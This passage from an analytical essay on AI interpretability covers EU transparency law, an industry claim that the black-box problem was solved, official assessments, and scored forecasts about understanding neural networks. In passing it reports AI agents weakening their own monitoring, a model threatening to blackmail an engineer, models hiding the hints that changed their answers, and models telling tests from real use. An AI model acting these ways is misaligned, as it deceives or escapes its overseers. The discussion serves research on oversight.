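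- Under Article 13, developers must make a system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately.
- Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits and interpret its output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available.
- Under Article 86, a person whom a decision harms can ask the organisation that made it for a clear account of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

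Article 86 covers more decisions than the GDPR because it applies even when a human made the final choice with a system's help, but it requires less explanation. An employer could comply by explaining that software ranked an applicant 40th out of 200, that the recruiter interviewed only the top 20, and that experience counted most, even if nobody knew what the software computed.

None of these rules requires anyone to trace a computation, and the word "sufficiently" leaves the threshold to technical standards. The Act lagged behind the research here. Two years before it became law, Bilodeau's team had proved that SHAP and similar scores can fail to show how an output would respond to a change in the input. A developer might still offer such scores as the way to interpret a system's output, and an overseer who relied on them could be confidently wrong.

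Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The standards were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement. During 2026 the Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. The postponement covers the chapter that contains Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in a later chapter, but it applies only to systems that the postponed chapter classifies as high-risk, so in practice probably no one will rely on it before then.

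### The claim that the problem was solved

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent him a letter of protest. The letter was public by 3 November, when McNamara (2023) wrote in *Open Source AI* that he had signed it and complained that the order's broad definitions threatened open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify.

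The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, signed the letter. So did Yann LeCun of Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. The Press Herald also named the heads of three technology companies: Amjad Masad of Replit, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Tobi Lütke of Shopify.

In its only sentence on opacity, the letter said that safety advocates often bring up the black-box nature of AI models, whose logic is not transparent, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The firm repeated the sentence in a submission to the UK Parliament, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* (If Anyone Builds It), a web page that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building superhuman AI. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, made the same claim to a US Senate forum on 6 December,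 writing in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem".

Casado named no advance, paper or model to support the claim that the black-box problem had been solved, but his argument depended on it. He maintained that open-source software is safe because thousands of people read every line and find the flaws, and that this makes heavy regulation unnecessary. The obvious objection is that nobody can read a model's weights the way they read code, so publishing the weights doesn't make the model easier to understand. If the black-box problem had been solved, this objection would no longer apply, and Casado could treat a published model like published code. In the same statement, he criticised people who warn of human extinction for offering "minimal or no data".

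Andreessen Horowitz submitted its *written evidence on Large Language Models* to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Much of it is the American text with the country changed. The national security section follows Casado's Senate statement almost word for word, warning that the UK will fall behind China if it lets its momentum wane, and one sentence still calls "America's AI leadership" crucial. The submission also argues that academics cannot afford to build large models and so depend on open ones. That argument is much stronger than the one about opacity, since nearly all the outside research on language models described so far used open models. The committee's report, *Large language models and generative AI*, says the inquiry received over 900 pages of written evidence and heard 41 expert witnesses, so the sentence about opacity was a very small part of what members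 had to consider.

The most likely candidate for a recent advance was the Bricken team's work on a one-layer model, published a month before the letter. No one had yet published a sparse autoencoder for a commercial model. The letter's claim was therefore a large exaggeration of the research at the time, and research as of late 2026 still doesn't support it.

In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) partly blamed Anthropic's publicity for the claim. That is plausible, but a firm that lobbies two governments about a technical question should consult someone who works on it.

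Researchers who did work on the problem rejected the claim. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that "almost any researcher in machine learning should have known that this statement was false". Leo Gao of OpenAI said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say that people don't understand how neural networks work. By June 2024 two of the claim's backers had given it up. Carmack said that he hadn't proofread the letter, and that the statement was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Casado acknowledged, when pressed, that it wasn't true. As far as *If Anyone Builds It* could establish, neither the firm nor any signatory had asked either government to correct the record. The book was written by opponents of the firm, but the firm or a signatory could easily rebut this finding by producing a correction.

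Casado was still optimistic about how well language models could be understood. In Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*, a podcast from June 2024, he said that "we can map them to formal systems and we know how they work". He meant that a transformer roughly averages over patterns in its training text, and that it uses information in a prompt in a way that resembles Bayesian reasoning, a standard rule for updating beliefs on new evidence. From this he expected, among other things, that a model would be less accurate where data are rare.

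This may be what the 2023 sentence should have said, but it is a different claim. The letter had defined the problem as the hidden logic behind a model's conclusions, and a person can know what kind of calculation a model performs without knowing why it gave a particular answer. When the host, Nathan Labenz, raised the Golden Gate Bridge feature as a sign that models represent meaning, Casado replied that it showed only structure, which people had put into the text. He was playing down the research that came closest to supporting what he had told the Senate six months earlier. Labenz thought researchers had made tremendous progress but were not close to understanding everything, which better matches the published work.

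### Official texts that treat opacity as unsolved

British legislators did not adopt the firm's view. In May 2024 a House of Commons committee chaired by Greg Clark published *Governance of AI*, which calls black-box operation perhaps the most far-reaching of AI's challenges. The committee wrote that the reasoning behind a system's recommendations "may be strictly unknowable". Public policy and science both depend on checking the reasons for a conclusion, and the committee feared this would be impossible for systems that nevertheless predict very well.

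The Commons committee also went beyond the evidence, in the opposite direction, by treating large models as impossible to explain. Researchers had not explained them, but nobody had shown that they could not, and that same month Templeton's team reported progress on a commercial model. The committee could accurately have said that nobody knew whether large models could be explained.

America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, comes closest to the research. It calls the inner workings of frontier systems "poorly understood" and says that technologists know how language models work at a high level but often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output. Casado had conflated these two kinds of understanding. The plan's description is consistent with the mixed results of the tracing method that Anthropic had published four months earlier.

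The plan called for fewer restrictions on AI companies and more open models, as Andreessen Horowitz had, but it gave opacity as a reason for research, so support for open models never required the claim that opacity was solved. It recommended that DARPA lead a programme on interpretability, which would be the agency's second after the one that ended in 2021. It did not require developers to explain anything.

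The case for that research had also changed. European lawmakers had been concerned about citizens facing unexplained refusals, while American advocates argued that opacity would stop the country from using its own technology. Bau Lab's *AI Action Plan RFI*, which university researchers submitted while the plan was being prepared, called interpretability the key to AI leadership and argued that many ambitious applications cannot be built while AI systems remain black boxes. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* quoted a 2021 national commission's warning that if AI systems are unpredictable, leaders will not adopt them and Congress will not fund them. This argument is weaker than it was in 2021, because companies and governments have since adopted language models on a huge scale without understanding them.

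The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 is the broadest statement of expert opinion on opacity. More than 100 experts wrote it under Yoshua Bengio, with the backing of over 30 countries. They consider the internal workings of general-purpose models still poorly understood and current interpretability methods too immature to give strong assurance of safety. They also report that models have become more likely to tell tests from real use. Their mandate was to summarise evidence without recommending policy. The report appeared before natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, but both tools are too limited to have changed the experts' judgement much.

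### Disclosing what companies already know

Some critics think official texts like these focus on the wrong kind of opacity. In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) argues that the industry's talk of black boxes creates a useful confusion about what can and cannot be known. Nobody can fully explain the weights, but a company knows which data it trained on, how it chose them, what hidden instructions it gives the model and how it alters users' text before or after the model processes it. Companies choose to keep these design decisions secret. One of his examples is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk promised would seek the truth about the universe. Salvaggio attributes its distinctive character to a line in its hidden instructions telling it to give "truthful and based insights".

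He also points out that the older campaign against black boxes was instead about withheld information. Activists who asked how banks automated loan decisions wanted to see the data and the criteria. The Dun & Bradstreet case was a dispute of that type, in which the company had the information but kept it secret.

Lobbyists can also switch between the two meanings of "black box". Stability AI's *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* offered open models as a transparent alternative to "black box technology owned and operated by Big Tech firms". The software company Red Hat used the term in the same way in evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, warning that workers cannot audit or defend the decisions of closed systems. Both companies had an interest in open software. Publishing a model solves the problem they describe and lets outsiders run experiments that would otherwise be impossible,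 but it doesn't explain how the model produces its outputs.

Others see incentives as part of the cause of opacity. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) uses the phrase "opacity by design" and discusses political and economic motives alongside complexity. It also warns that simplified explanations give only an "ersatz understanding" of a model. One of its examples, a model that mistook a husky for a wolf, is weaker than it looks because Ribeiro's team built in that fault on purpose. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that black-box models let their designers hide things even when accompanied by explanations, and that there is often no excuse for using one where a readable model performs as well. Rudin's results support this for credit scores and similar tabular data, but nobody has a readable language model that performs as well as the black-box ones.

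Salvaggio accepts Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's statement that developers do not understand how their own creations work, but he overstates what is known. He writes that what appears most often in the training data appears most often in a model's text, and that a model which threatened to blackmail an engineer was only following patterns set up by its prompt. The prompt's design was largely responsible for the threat. But a rule about frequent words doesn't predict that a model will identify Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, or do arithmetic internally while copying a sentence about a painting.

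His main distinction still holds, and EU law now partly reflects it. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the content they trained on, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply. Developers can comply without advances in interpretability. Such disclosures would help someone who suspects a model learned from biased or stolen material. They would not have helped OpenAI learn why its agents weakened its monitoring, because OpenAI already had the information they would contain.

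## Dated predictions about understanding networks, and how they have fared

Andreessen Horowitz told two governments that the black-box problem was resolved. Anyone who knew the research could check that claim immediately because it was about the present. Predictions are harder to check. Many people have said that researchers will one day understand neural networks, or that they never will, but few have said both what would count as understanding and when to check for it.

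### What AI researchers expected

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Of these, 912 answered a question about whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choice. In the question, "true reasons" meant that the AI correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way people can understand, whether or not the decision is right.

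Only 20% of respondents gave this better than even odds. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that 26% chose "very unlikely" (under 10%), 35% "unlikely" (10–40%), 20% about even, 15% "likely" (60–90%) and 5% "very likely" (over 90%). Taking the midpoint of each range gives an average of about 36%.

The evidence since then mostly supports the doubters. In Anthropic's tests, Claude models often left out the hint or reward that had changed their answers. But the question sets no threshold for how often an explanation has to be right, so if systems in 2028 explain themselves correctly 80% of the time, both sides could claim to have won. The question is also about what users can know from the system's own explanation, so a developer who found the true reason with internal tools would not settle it.

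The median survey respondent saw an even chance that, in 2043, at least some leading systems would be trustworthy in explaining their actions. Respondents seem to have expected slow progress over fifteen years. They may have expected even less progress than their answers suggest, because "at least some systems" is an easier test than "typical systems".

Grace and colleagues warn against relying too much on their respondents, who are experts in AI but not in forecasting. Only 15% of the people they contacted took part. Small changes in wording also had large effects elsewhere in the survey. The estimated time until machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task was 17 years when the team asked respondents for the year, but 34 years when it asked for the probability by certain fixed years.

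### A bet on ideas unknown in 2006

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who campaigns against superhuman AI, set the nearest deadline with his Manifold market *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern…?*, where people bet play money on the answer and the price serves as a probability. Yudkowsky will resolve the market yes if he judges that anyone has found a pattern inside a large language model whose meaning was unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006.

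He ruled out many possible findings in advance. Finding where a model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower would not count, because early AI programs could already represent such a fact. Finding map coordinates, standard statistical methods such as linear regression, or learning algorithms from the neuroscience of 2006 or earlier inside a model would not count either. According to a comment on Manifold, the finding must also teach people something new about how meaning can be represented in general, not just reveal a pattern that nobody knew was in the model.

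Yudkowsky reasoned that programs built on the old ideas could not hold a realistic conversation or invent good jokes, and that language models can, so they must contain something new. He doubted that anyone would find it by the end of 2026. His argument is weakest where it infers new patterns from new abilities, because a model might talk like a person by combining an enormous number of familiar patterns. In that case, the market would resolve no even if researchers could explain a whole conversation.

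None of the findings described so far clearly qualifies. Going from Dallas to Texas to Austin is a two-step inference of a kind that early AI programs could make. The J-space may be the most interesting candidate, but Gurnee's team likened it to the global workspace, a theory of the brain that predates 2006. If they are right, their finding probably fails the test.

The market price was 26% in May 2026. Some months earlier, a single purchase had moved it from 32% to 35%, so a change of a few points is weak evidence about the research.

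### How to score a forecast

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 26% forecast scores 0.26², or about 0.07, if Yudkowsky answers no, and 0.74², or about 0.55, if he answers yes. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

The formula rewards people for saying what they believe. A trader who thinks the chance is 26% and says so can expect a score of about 0.19, where lower is better. If she says 0% to sound decisive, she can expect 0.26.

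A single score is weak evidence of skill, though. If the answer is no, a person who said 5% will score 0.0025 and look much better than the market. But if 20 of 100 such questions came out yes, saying 5% each time would average 0.18, worse than the 0.16 from saying 26%. Only a long series of questions could show this difference, and nobody has one for interpretability.

### What Amodei and Ho predicted

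In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei set a goal for Anthropic that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He also said he would bet "strongly", though he gave no probability, that at the current rate of progress interpretability would become an "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years. By this he meant a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced systems.

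The goal is not really a forecast, since a company can set a goal that it expects to miss. Amodei himself worried about the timing. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, but he bet on having the MRI only by some point between 2030 and 2035. On those dates, people would use such systems for three to nine years without a reliable way to examine them. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could spend on interpretability. That would help, but it wouldn't close the gap unless the powerful systems also arrived later than 2026 or 2027.

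Nobody has a full list of the problems in a real model, so it is also hard to tell whether a tool detects "most" of them. A fair test would use planted faults. Outsiders could prepare 100 models with one hidden fault each and 100 without any. A tool that found more than half of the faults and raised few false alarms on the clean models could reasonably be said to have met the goal.

Anthropic is not close to reliable detection on published evidence. Even with natural language autoencoders, its automated auditors usually missed a planted motive when they had no access to the training data. That result comes from a single model, and the tools may improve. The deadline is less than four weeks away if "by 2027" means the start of that year, or a year later if it means the end.

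Anthropic also made a smaller promise that is easier to check. In the May 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company committed to using interpretability findings in its assessments of Claude's behaviour, and to validating its methods on intentionally misaligned models, by 1 October. On 19 October Anthropic reported that all its recent system cards included evidence from interpretability, but that it had done less testing with misaligned models than it had intended. It then retired the goal. Because the promise was to use the tools, keeping most of it doesn't show how many problems they find. None of the roadmap's remaining dated goals is about interpretability, although the roadmap covers only some of the company's priorities.

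Eric Ho, the chief executive of Goodfire, made a bolder prediction in a 2025 interview for Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. The host asked whether people would ever confidently understand a network's features, circuits and weights, and in what year. Ho replied that "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out" and told his hosts to hold him to it. The episode's introduction turned this into a prediction that "we'll fully decode neural nets by 2028".

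Just before giving the date, Ho said that the answer might look nothing like features and circuits, and might require a new idea of what a network's basic units are. That is a sensible view of an unfinished science, but it means nobody can now say what "all" includes. Ho could declare success with a theory that explains much less than his listeners expected.

He gave no probability either. Reading "hold me to this" as 90% would give him a score of 0.01 if he is right and 0.81 if he is wrong. Goodfire's best published result concerns one neuron at a time, and explaining everything would also mean explaining how the parts work together. Two years is very little time for that, even with AI agents doing much of the work.

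### An argument that understanding will shrink

David Beer, a sociologist who studies algorithms, predicted the opposite in The Conversation in 2023, arguing that people will probably understand AI's decisions less and less as AI becomes more important. He based this on the history of neural networks. In 1956 the mathematician Jack Cowan visited Wilfred Taylor in London to see his learning machine, an early neural network, and concluded that Taylor did not really understand it. David Rumelhart, who helped revive neural networks in the 1980s, later said of his early models that "we just didn't understand them".

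Beer thinks the opacity of neural networks is more than a side effect of their complexity. In his view, designers modelled their systems on the brain, itself a mystery, and the field came to treat opacity as a sign that a system was advanced. He sees the same attraction to mystery in the term "hidden layers".

Neural networks have long been opaque, but this history doesn't show that they must become more so. Nanda's team later wrote down the formula a small network uses to add, which Taylor could not do for his machine. The term "hidden layer" is also weak evidence of a taste for mystery, because it only means a layer between the input and the output. In a 2018 Financial Times article that Beer also quotes, Richard Waters wrote that there is "no way of tracking this process" to find out exactly why a computer gives a particular answer. By 2025, researchers could partly track it for some answers.

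Beer's prediction could still turn out to be right in one sense. Suppose researchers' tools can handle models twice as large every year, while the largest models triple in size. If the tools cover a tenth of the largest model today, in three years they will handle eight times as much as they do now but cover only about 3% of the largest model. An optimist could cite the eightfold increase, and Beer could cite the smaller share. He did not say whether he meant the amount understood or the share, and at times he was writing about understanding AI's influence on society rather than the models themselves.

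### Where the predictions stand

| Forecaster and date | Wording | Stated confidence | Deadline | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents to Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Possible for users "to know the true reasons" for a typical system's choice | Median answer 10–40% | 2028 | Open; evidence so far points to no |
| The same survey | At least some systems "can be trusted to accurately explain their actions" | Median answer 40–60% | 2043 | Open |
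| Traders in Yudkowsky's market on Manifold, May 2026 | A useful pattern in a language model that was unfamiliar in 2006 | 26% | End of 2026 | Open; no clear candidate |
| Amodei, April 2025 | "Interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" | None; a goal | "By 2027" | Not met so far |
| Amodei, April 2025 | A reliable "MRI for AI" | "Bet strongly" | 2030 to 2035 | Open |
| Ho, 2025 | "We're gonna figure it all out" | None; "hold me to this" | 2028 | Open; far from met |
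| Anthropic, May 2026 | Assessments use interpretability, and tests on misaligned models check the methods | None; a goal | 1 October 2026 | Mostly met |
| Beer, 2023 | "Likely to understand the decisions and impacts of AI even less over time" | "Likely" | None | Impossible to score |

Only one of these deadlines has clearly passed, and it was for a company's promise about its own procedures. The market price is the only single probability, which the Brier formula requires. The survey's ranges need a rough conversion first. At an average of 36%, the respondents would score 0.13 if the answer is no and 0.41 if it is yes.

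### Why there are so few to score

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on a regular survey of AI forecasts, observes that little work has systematically mapped what experts and the public believe about AI's future. There are even fewer forecasts to map for interpretability, and those that exist often lack something they need, such as a deadline. In Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?*, traders put the figure at 33% in April 2026. The market resolves only when researchers generally agree that the work is complete, so 33% is not the share of the work done, although the title suggests it is. A commenter on Manifold pointed out this mismatch between the title and the rules. The market also has no deadline, so people who bet against completion can never collect.

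GPT-2 is at least a good subject for a prediction, since it will not change. Most forecasters chose "state-of-the-art" or "very advanced" systems, which developers replace every few months. Templeton's team found its millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and people have long since moved on to other models. A method can therefore succeed completely on the model its inventors had in mind without fulfilling such a prediction.

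Researchers have also changed what they count as success. *Zoom In* made three broad claims about features, circuits and universality, and later researchers hoped for a complete list of features. By the end of 2025 Neel Nanda, who had worked out how a network adds, preferred to measure progress on practical safety problems. There were good scientific reasons for this change, since the old target had proved hard to reach and may have been the wrong one. But few people go back to check forecasts about a target the field has moved away from. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a 2026 workshop, described a field divided between pragmatic and ambitious approaches and still referred to "our current lack of understanding".

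Many of the forecasters also have something to gain. When Ho named 2028, his host joked that this was just in time for his next round of funding, and Ho called himself "very biased" in the same interview. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire, and Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. The pessimists have interests too. Yudkowsky campaigns on the view that nobody understands these systems and will judge his own market, and Beer had a new book on algorithmic thinking. These interests are a reason to ask forecasters for a number and a test that somebody else can run, but they don't make the forecasts wrong. Excluding everyone with an interest would leave mostly amateurs, because the people who know most about a field usually work in it.

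### How forecasts of AI's abilities compare

Predictions about what AI will be able to do are much better documented than predictions about understanding networks. The annual State of AI Report ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The 48% success rate doesn't measure calibration, because how good it is depends on how bold the predictions were, but readers can at least see which ones were wrong.

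In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous open problems in mathematics, by December 2027. By his account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though full validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, his forecast gets a Brier score of 0.86.

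The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 were no more accurate. They expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem of that kind, and it may have taken only three. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts for several other tests were also fairly close. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

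The same researchers underestimated the pace of AI progress, but that doesn't show they were also too pessimistic about explaining AI, the other side of Amodei's race. AI agents now do some interpretability research, so faster progress in AI should speed it up. But the same progress produces larger models with more to explain, and the survey question is about whatever systems exist in 2028.

Todd's rule is that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and eighteen. Ho's deadline was about three years away, so the rule would give a date between 2028 and 2034. There is little reason to trust the rule here, because Todd derived it from claims about AI capabilities, which developers spend far more on than interpretability and can measure more easily. A computer can mark a model's answers on FrontierMath within minutes, but researchers have no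 known correct explanation of why the model gave those answers, except in the few cases where they planted the reason themselves.
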